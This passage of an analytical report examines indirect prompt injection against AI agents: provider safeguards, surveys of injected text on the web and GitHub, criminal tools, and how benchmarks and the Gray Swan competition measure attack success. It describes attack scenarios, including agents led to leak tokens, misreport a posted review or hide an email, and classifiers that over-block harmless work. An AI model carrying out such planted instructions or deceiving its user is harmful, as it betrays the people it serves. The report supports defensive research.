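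When the user is the attacker, the company that runs the model is left to defend against misuse, because the attacker's requests have to pass through its servers. It can train the model to refuse, screen requests with classifiers, monitor for suspicious patterns, ban accounts, and reserve its most dangerous capabilities for customers it has vetted.

Classifiers can add substantial protection beyond what training provides, at least against known methods. In 2026 a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure covers one technique that the developer had already studied, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier would block a new one.

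Monitoring can catch attacks that refusals and classifiers miss, because a provider can look at thousands of requests together. Scanning one network is normal work for a security tester, but scanning dozens of unrelated organisations at several requests a second looks suspicious. However, a pattern takes time to appear, and the attacker can do damage in the meantime. One ShinyHunters operator went from a single stolen token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud account in about three hours.

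Bans work only if the provider knows who is using an account. ShinyHunters operators stole AI access keys from the companies they attacked and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, as far as the provider could tell, the requests came from a legitimate customer.

Verified access checks users before they can do harm. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to people and organisations it has vetted. In September 2026 it was still preparing to relax the cybersecurity safeguards through its verification programme. By 9 November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for access to Mythos for cybersecurity or biology work.

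Anthropic reports that only one case of the misuse it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos models. That case was distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. This is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test of the safeguards, because Fable 5 was off the market for part of that time and the attackers evidently managed well enough with the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A provider can also count only the misuse it finds. None of these controls affects an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

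### The cost to legitimate security work

Security testers ask agents for much the same things as criminals do, but with the system owner's consent. Refusal training seems to hinder testers little. In the coding test, Mythos 5.1 helped in 98.4% of the runs with permitted requests, so the model itself would rarely refuse a tester wrongly.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, a more capable model, and acknowledges that its classifiers will block some harmless and borderline work as a result. They make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic has loosened one rule that mattered to defenders and now lets all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

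Cyber safeguards also affect people who do no security work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) noted that Anthropic had published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When these safeguards trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Users had complained in July that Fable 5 seemed less intelligent after its return, and according to paddo, an outside benchmarking company traced this to the same kind of substitution.

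The substitution can make an honest user less safe, because a safeguard against malicious users can pass the honest user's request to an older model that outside attackers can hijack more easily. In one of Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1, every successful prompt injection occurred when the older model answered, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Verification avoids some of these problems because it gives the provider evidence that the model lacks. As with the forged approvals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian discuss, a model that relies only on the conversation will either help some spies or turn away some honest testers. Checking the customer's identity and employer can separate many of them. This probably works best for established security companies, which can easily document what they do. A student or freelance researcher may struggle to do so,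 and would then have to use the more restricted model.

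## How common are real attacks?

Nobody knows how often attackers hijack agents. Researchers have counted planted instructions on the web and on GitHub, and security companies have counted what their products detect, but hardly anyone has counted victims. News coverage often confuses these counts. In April 2026 Google published a survey of archived web pages, where the planted instructions seemed to be mostly pranks or experiments. Google did not observe any agents reading the pages. Yet AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", and *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) likewise described attacks on AI systems in everyday use.

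It helps to separate four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's demonstration | An attack can work on a particular product | Zenity's attacks on browser agents | Whether anyone else has tried it |
| Injected text found in public | Somebody wrote instructions for AI systems | Hidden text on a web page | Whether an agent read it, and whether its author meant harm |
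| An attempt against a working agent | Somebody targeted a system in use | The instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder | How many other attempts there were |
| An attack with a victim | Somebody suffered a loss | Cline, if an injection did start that attack | How many victims never noticed |

Headlines can make a demonstration sound like a real attack. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test of an unprotected email summariser that the security company Forcepoint had set up itself.

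### A survey of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most thorough count of injected text on the web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), first appeared in April 2026. It covers about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That sample contains 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website).

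They searched these pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, drawn from earlier research and published attacks and expanded with synonyms. The search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and checked them in context, because tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases. A match counted only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

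Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They retrieved only pages that matched a search phrase, so these results help show what injections are for, but not how common they are.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of all 15,387 | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them write nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
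| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several aims. Most of these texts seem to come from site owners who dislike AI systems collecting their pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the injections, while user comments accounted for under 2%. Attacks like the one on Comet, which began with a Reddit comment, therefore seem rare in this sample, though Common Crawl may miss much of social media.

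The number of injections is also a poor guide to how many people write them, because 54 templates account for 95% of the total, and one template appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts.

Many of the injections were old. Of the pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then. We can't infer from this whether injections were becoming more common overall, because the researchers traced back only pages that still had one in October 2025.

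### Would they have worked?

To estimate how many injections could have worked, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's complete response, for 5,200 runs in total. The model followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

Small models were the most vulnerable, at 4.2%, compared with 0.6% for commercial models such as GPT. On plain text, the rate was 3.9% across all models and 8% for small models. Plain text removes the page's formatting, which might otherwise reveal that somebody had hidden the sentence from human readers. The other formats look safer partly because some pages were too long for the model to process. With the complete server response, models failed to produce a usable answer in about a quarter of the runs.

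We can't multiply 1.6% by 15,387 to get the number of working injections on the web, because the researchers sampled distinct texts, and a rare one had the same chance of selection as one copied onto thousands of pages. The models also had no tools, and following an injection could mean something as harmless as answering in German. A model that does that might still refuse to send a password. In six runs, the model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

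### What Google and the security companies saw

Google searched Common Crawl with a similar method, using its Gemini model to classify the matches before people reviewed them. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, notices to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. It didn't find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

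Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts behind this percentage, so we can't tell whether the increase was a few pages or a few thousand.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming picture in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026. It concluded from its own monitoring data that attackers were actively using indirect prompt injection. In 14.2% of the cases it detected, the attackers aimed to destroy data. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, the closest category, which covers planted commands, made up only 1%.

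The two groups probably looked at different pages. Unit 42 also gave percentages without a total, and it rated severity by what would happen if an injection worked, not by how likely it was to work. On this scale, a copyright notice on a personal website was "critical" because it also included a request for a company's contact details.

Unit 42's most convincing case is a scam advertisement from December 2025. The page contained 24 injections intended to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. The scammer clearly wanted to make money dishonestly and had put in some effort. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a real advert-checking system.

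Other companies have published similar finds. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten pages that Forcepoint found in 2026, but doesn't identify any victims. One of the pages, which tries to get an agent to send $5,000, was also among Unit 42's cases, so adding the two lists would count it twice. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

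Sewani takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition but no evidence of coordination. People may be copying a joke or a warning from each other.

All these security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have an interest in making the threat look serious. They also mainly see their own customers' traffic and the pages they choose to search. Google sells AI agents, so it has its own interests too.

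### Attempts against agents on GitHub

Attacks are easier to recognise on GitHub, where a stranger's bug report may go straight to an agent with access to a project's credentials. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. They looked for text that agents receive but GitHub doesn't display to people. They called it an attack only if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests.

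Researchers found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. Of these, 43 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the hidden texts came from projects coordinating their own agents. Most of the rest set the style of AI-written reviews or told agents to keep out.

The 43 attacks look more deliberate than most injections on the web. More than half targeted an agent run by the project's maintainers, and one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. In July 2026, for instance, somebody filed a bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project to try to make the agent that checks for duplicate reports expose an access token.

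When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but none after the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text. These tests don't show whether any agent obeyed on GitHub itself. But a single success can be serious, as the Cline case suggests.

The study also found that hidden text addressed to AI systems more than doubled in four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new bug reports and proposed changes. Much of the increase may not come from attackers, because messages from projects to their own agents grew fivefold in that time.

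### Are criminals interested?

In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, the tools produced emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for agents, and subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

This is good evidence that some criminals expect to make money from prompt injection, or at least from selling tools for it, but it doesn't show that the tools work. Proofpoint called them experimental, doubted whether agents would process the instructions in one of the PDF files, and had not seen the email technique in regular or large-scale use. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also notes that Proofpoint hadn't established widespread exploitation.

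In May 2026, Check Point Research reported attacks closer to actual criminal use. These were phishing campaigns whose emails contained invisible instructions meant to get them past AI-powered mail filters. As with the scam advertisement, the criminal doesn't need to take over an agent with powerful tools. The AI only has to wrongly let an email through to a person, who could then be defrauded.

Check Point Research's best-known figure, from its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), is harder to interpret. The report states that detections of longer malicious payloads (the text that carries an attack) rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Longer payloads are more typical of attacks hidden in documents and web pages, so the company took the rise as a sign that indirect injection was becoming more important in practice.

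That inference is reasonable but uncertain. Detections could also have risen because Check Point gained different customers, improved its detector, or saw more companies testing their own agents. Check Point still claims in a summary headline on its *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* page that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold, although the text under it refers only to longer payloads. In its press material, Check Point more carefully called the increase "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine.

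Some attempts come from established companies. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were meant to prevent abuse and promised to stop. Researchers counting attacks could reasonably class these prompts as either defence or attempted data theft.

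### Why the counts may be wrong

Some counts are too high because detectors flag words regardless of why somebody wrote them. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed text from AI review tools and project owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many were ordinary English, and others were security reports or tests of injection detectors. Even a real injection may be a joke. Sewani's ten cases include a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to keep mentioning cows.

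The counts probably also miss some attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched only for known kinds of text, so they could have missed unfamiliar wording, other languages and instructions inside images. A malicious site can also show its injection only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a harmless page. And public surveys don't cover private mailboxes or company files, where an attacker would probably find the most valuable data.

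Victims may not notice an attack. In Zenity's calendar demonstration, the user saw only that Comet had dealt with a meeting. Proofpoint found that one of the advertised tools tries to make the agent delete the instructions afterwards. A company that discovers an attack often has no duty to publish it. Many countries require companies to report serious leaks of personal data, but the public may never learn that an agent was involved. Public incident databases can list only what somebody discloses.

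### What the numbers mean for users

The number of harmful attacks depends on three things that the surveys mostly don't measure:

harmful attacks = N × p × q

Here N is the number of times agents read a malicious injection, p is the share of those times that the model follows it, and q is the share of those cases in which the agent has the access needed to do harm. Counts of pages with injections don't give us N, since millions of agents may read one page and none may read another. The tests by Khodayari and colleagues give a rough idea of p for summaries, but not for agents with tools. Nobody has published a good estimate of q.

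By a rough calculation from the web survey, an agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter an injection about once every three and a half years, and the injection would probably be harmless. A company with 10,000 such agents would encounter about eight a day. Real agents don't read pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites.

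These averages don't apply to someone an attacker has targeted. Anyone can send them an email, and an assistant that reads the whole mailbox will probably read it. Their risk depends mainly on how much the attacker wants the data, how well the model resists the attack and what the agent can access.

The web surveys don't identify any victims, and there are few publicly confirmed cases of harm elsewhere. Cline is probably one. Successful injections have probably caused much less harm than ordinary phishing so far, although this could be wrong if thefts have gone unnoticed.

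Attacks on agents may cause more harm in the next few years than they have so far. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to attack agents because deceiving people still works so well. Google expects attempts to become more frequent and sophisticated soon, because hijacked agents can now do more for attackers, who can also use AI to make attacks cheaper.

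## How is an agent's resistance measured?

Researchers measure how often an agent with tools would follow a malicious instruction by attacking it on purpose and counting the successes, since surveys of web pages don't measure this. They usually report an attack success rate, but one set of results can yield very different rates depending on what is counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of their attempts, but at least one attempt worked in 35% of the scenarios.

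### The parts of a test

A test of indirect prompt injection needs a user task, a place the attacker controls, a target action, a judge that decides whether the attack worked, and a check that the agent still does its job. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) is a small test with all five, in which the agent helps run a computer network.

| Part | In this test |
|---|---|
| User task | An operator asks the agent to look into a problem, such as lost data or a failed login |
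| Place the attacker controls | The text of a support ticket, alert, log or chat message |
| Target action | An unsafe tool call, such as changing the network's configuration without approval |
| Judge | A comparison of the agent's tool call with a list of unsafe actions for that scenario |
| Usefulness check | Ordinary tasks, plus ten configuration changes that really do have approval |

Shayoni and colleagues ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small open models, for 240 runs in all. In each run, the agent read a task and a message, then proposed one tool call. Without any defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of runs.

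Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that they often score only safety and leave out usefulness. In the network test by Shayoni and colleagues, one defence banned the tool that changes the configuration, and unsafe actions fell to 5%. The rate was 18% to 26% with warnings added to the prompt and 10% with a second model reviewing the choice. The ban would have ranked second out of six defences in a test made up only of attacks, but it also stopped the agents from making any of the ten approved changes.

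The best defence checked each proposed change against the official approval record. It allowed every approved change and no unsafe action in 240 runs. Zero successes in a test doesn't establish zero risk, though. A standard formula gives the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes in n runs:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

For 240 runs the limit is about 1.6%. That is a little optimistic, because the 240 runs were 80 scenarios repeated on three models. By the same formula, Claude Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9% of similar scenarios. When ordinary software enforces a rule, engineers can also read its code to see what it will block. They can't do that with a model's trained behaviour, so they depend much more on counting successful attacks.

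The judge can be a program or another language model. A program can reliably check whether the agent called a particular tool with particular details. It can't easily tell whether the agent's answer misled the user, so some tests add a model as a second judge, but that model also makes mistakes. Even established tests can have faulty judges. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic reports working with Gray Swan to correct grading problems in a well-known benchmark that Gray Swan ran. Scores in Anthropic's earlier reports may not match the new ones.

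### Why fixed sets of attacks wear out

Early benchmarks used attacks that their developers had written in advance. InjecAgent (2024) tested agents with tools and sorted the attacks by the kind of harm they caused. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 was vulnerable to these attacks 24% to 47% of the time. AgentDojo (2024) provided an environment for testing defences as well as attacks. WASP (2025) tested agents that operate web pages. According to Dziemian and colleagues, none of the three covers coding agents or requires the attack to stay hidden from the user.

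Once a set of attacks is public, developers can train their models against it, and a model that resists known attacks may still fail on new ones. Anthropic warns in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that fixed sets of attacks can therefore give "a false sense of security".

A fixed set also stops being informative when every new model does well on it. Anthropic has retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan had built from an earlier competition, because several generations of Claude models had scored at or near the maximum. Such a test can still detect when a model has got worse, but it can't show which of two good models is better.

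### The Gray Swan competition

A competition can avoid some of these problems by paying people to invent new attacks. Gray Swan ran one for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes and published the results in March 2026. It designed the 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in 8.

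Each scenario began partway through a conversation. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and the participant could write part of a marketing message in the inbox. The goal was to get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In another, a user wanted to post a five-star product review. The participant controlled the text of another customer's review and had to get the assistant to post a one-star review while telling the user that the five-star one had been posted.

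Dziemian and colleagues added the requirement to deceive the user because people mostly read an agent's final answer and not the long log of what it did. A program judged whether the agent had carried out the target action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included hiding the attack, and every score had to pass a threshold of 7. They used both judges in 32 scenarios, only the program in seven, and only the model in two. They based the threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't check it against this data.

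Under this rule, an agent that took the harmful action and then told the user usually counted as resisting. The published success rates therefore understate how often agents took harmful actions. The program found the target action in about 16% of attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and roughly half of those also passed the second judge. It found the action in 1% to 3% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

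The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The main results exclude four pilot scenarios. In the other 37, some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool use, 3.13% on computer use and 2.51% on coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lowest because they built those scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble models' safety training data. If so, some of the difference comes from how they built the test. The order also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% in tool use. Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable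 in computer use than in tool use (1.1% compared with 0.6%).

### Are more capable models harder to hijack?

In 2022, the most capable version of GPT-3 was the easiest to hijack. In the competition, more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. A correlation of −1 would mean that better scores always went with lower attack success rates, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With only 13 models, a value this far from zero would turn up by chance about 30% of the time, so the result neither establishes a link nor rules one out.

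Some pairs of models suggest that the developer's training matters more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models, falling from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The Claude models presumably had similar safety training, which would make any effect of capability easier to see, but three models are a very small sample.

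### Attacks that carry over

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, was one of the most vulnerable. But none of the attacks that had succeeded against it worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

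Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks strong enough to beat a well-trained model exploit more basic weaknesses that most models share in how they follow instructions. But the attacks may look more portable than they are, because the people who broke Opus 4.5 were probably among the most skilled, and participants could adapt what had worked on one model to another.

A developer learns little about a strong model by testing it with attacks that worked on a weak one. The collection also consisted mainly of attacks on weak models, with 344 that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5. This helps explain why only 2.5% of the collection worked on Opus 4.5.

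The choice of attacks also changed how the models compared. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to attack by a wide margin, but on the shared collection, 45% of attacks worked on it, fewer than on Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

### What the competition leaves open

Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attacks, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause, down to the details of the tool call. Real attackers, such as someone emailing a stranger's assistant, usually have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message.

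The attack success rates average over participants of every skill level, including beginners, and exclude harmful actions that the agent disclosed, so a skilled attacker who didn't care about being noticed could well do better. Participants also couldn't follow up on a partial success with a second message in the same conversation.

Effort was also uneven, as about 50 people accounted for roughly 88% of the activity and everyone could choose which models and scenarios to attack. The organisers limited the bias by hiding the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. The ranking of the models is therefore better evidence than the exact percentages. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models came out best, although participants couldn't tell which model they were attacking.

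Ten of the 13 models ran without extended thinking, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. It isn't clear whether this made them more or less resistant. When the researchers replayed the collected attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without, so thinking seemed to help. But Anthropic reports that on the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic couldn't explain this difference and found no such pattern in its other tests of that model.

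The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen for attacks, so the results apply to the models themselves. A finished product with working filters might do better.

### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

Published figures for prompt injection mostly use one of three counts.

| Rate | What it measures | Example from the competition or a system card |
|---|---|---|
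| Per attempt | The share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the competition |
| Per scenario | The share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 13 of 37 (35%) for Opus 4.5 in the competition |
| After k attempts | The chance that an attacker with k attempts succeeds at least once | 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15 for Opus 5, on a later Gray Swan benchmark |

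A success rate "per attempt" depends on which attempts are counted. The competition divided successes by all attempts, for an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by only the attempts that participants submitted for judging would have given 12.8%. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.6 counts only the injections that the agent saw. This is sensible because an agent that never reached the malicious page would otherwise look secure.

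A rate per scenario means little without the number of attempts behind it, because more attempts give the attacker more chances. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of failing k times in a row would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success would then be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5%, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and would pass 50% after 139.

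The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which we can check. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks based on their results. The agent operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking and without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts at each goal, the attacker reached 78.6% of the goals.

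If each attempt had been independent and had the same chance of success, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. But Shade still had not achieved some goals after 200 attempts. It probably achieved 11 goals and failed at three, because the percentages in Anthropic's results match a test with 14 goals, the number Anthropic gives for the same kind of test in July.

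The formula overestimates mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has two scenarios. Attacks work 10% of the time in one and never in the other, so the average rate is 5%. After 100 attempts at each, the formula predicts a success rate of 99.4%, but the attacker will almost certainly have broken one scenario and can't break the other, so the true figure is 50%. With n scenarios, the correct calculation gives each its own chance, pᵢ, and then averages:

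(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

When the chances of success differ between scenarios, the result is lower than the simple formula gives for the average chance, for any k above 1. An attacker who learns from failures raises the result, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. In the tests below, differences between scenarios evidently had the larger effect. All four tests used extended thinking and no extra safeguards, with 200 attempts per scenario.

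| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken | Simple formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% | Practically 100% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 (50%) | Practically 100% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |

The last two rows show almost the same success rate per attempt but quite different risks. In coding, successes were spread over a third of the scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, where attacks worked about 7.5% of the time. An attacker would soon succeed in that scenario, but all 200 attempts in each of the other 13 failed.

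The competition shows the same clustering. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 325 per scenario. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the simple formula predicts that attackers would succeed in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Participants spread their attempts unevenly, which may explain part of the gap.

A set-up can also look safer by one rate and less safe by the other. In the July computer-use test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts with thinking and 6.21% without, so the model did slightly better with thinking off. But the attacker succeeded at least once in seven of the 14 scenarios with thinking and in nine without. With so few scenarios, neither difference is strong evidence that one set-up is safer.

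For a company choosing a model, the success rate per attempt is most relevant to attacks that reach many agents once each, such as an instruction on a popular web page. The rate after many attempts is more relevant if someone is likely to target the company and keep trying. Researchers should measure the rate after many attempts directly, because calculating it from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent can be badly wrong. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic reported in July, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, whereas the calculation would have predicted 38% within 15.

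### Fixed and adaptive attackers

The number of attempts matters less if the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacks in a fixed set don't change in response to the target. In Wang and colleagues' tests of browser agents, an adaptive attacker did far better by revising its attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is the usual reference on adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that these attacks can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A developer has to choose a defence first, and the attacker can then look for whatever it missed. A test that uses only attacks that predate the defence leaves out this second step.

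Even with an adaptive attacker, a test's result depends on how good the attacker is. Using an earlier version of Shade, Anthropic recorded no successful computer-use attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Anthropic and Gray Swan then produced a stronger version, which succeeded against the same model 28.0% of the time with one attempt and reached 78.6% of the goals within 200 attempts. The earlier result therefore mostly reflected the attacker's limits.

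An agent's resistance in one setting is weak evidence of its resistance in another. Shade's attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in coding tests, even with 200 attempts per goal, but they achieved most of their goals when the same model operated a computer through its screen.

Some tests fall between fixed and adaptive. For the July coding results, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios using earlier models, then used it to attack newer ones. Shade's attacks were therefore well adapted to the scenarios but may have been better suited to the older models. The competition showed that attacks developed on weaker models often fail on stronger ones, so Opus 5's low attack success rates in coding might rise if Shade were trained against Opus 5 itself. For the computer-use test, Anthropic says that Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases.

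Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark current by holding new competitions and adding the attacks people find. Between Anthropic's July and September reports, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Better attacks may not explain all of the increase, because the September test also added classifiers that sometimes pass a request to an older model. Either way, scores from different editions of the benchmark aren't comparable.

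Refreshing the attacks also creates a fairness problem. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models they target, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't in the competition. In September, Anthropic therefore reported results only for models that the competitions hadn't targeted. Comparisons between companies are also less reliable because Gray Swan tests other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

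Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests are harsher than most real attacks. The attacker can practise on the exact scenarios, the agent always encounters the injection, and nobody intervenes however many attempts fail. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That argument is stronger for a company that monitors its agents than for a person whose assistant reads email unattended. An attacker may also be able to practise on their own copy of a widely sold product, so the eventual victim sees none of the failed attempts.

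## Can a reported attack be reproduced?

A report that an attack worked can be true even if the same attack fails on the next try. The model may respond differently to the same input, the vendor may have changed the product, the second tester may have set up the agent differently, or the web page may have changed.

### Why a second try can fail

When a model writes, the software usually picks each token partly at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, but testers can't always choose this. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and set the temperature to zero where possible, but GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 didn't accept the setting. Small variations also add up over several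 steps. If an attack needs four actions in a row and the agent takes each with 90% probability, the attack works about 66% of the time.

Vendors can change a model or its filters on their own servers without telling anyone. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak by the time it disclosed the flaw, so readers could not reproduce the attack on the live product. The same product can use different models for different requests, as Fable does when its safeguards pass a request to an older model. Because the Gray Swan competition ran with vendors' filters switched off, an attack from it may fail on a finished product that uses the same model.

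Whether an attack can be reproduced also depends on the harness and permissions. An attack that needs a logged-in mailbox will fail for a tester who hasn't connected one. Session length can also matter. Li and colleagues cite a study in which agents' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the context passed 100,000 tokens, so an attack found late in a long session may not work in a fresh chat.

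Web pages change as well. Site owners delete comments, adverts rotate, and some sites show different visitors different pages. A tester can save a copy, but then the agent is no longer using the real site. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets authorised testers add test injections to real pages as their agent loads them, so they can run repeatable tests on the sites the agent uses.

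### The Gray Swan reruns

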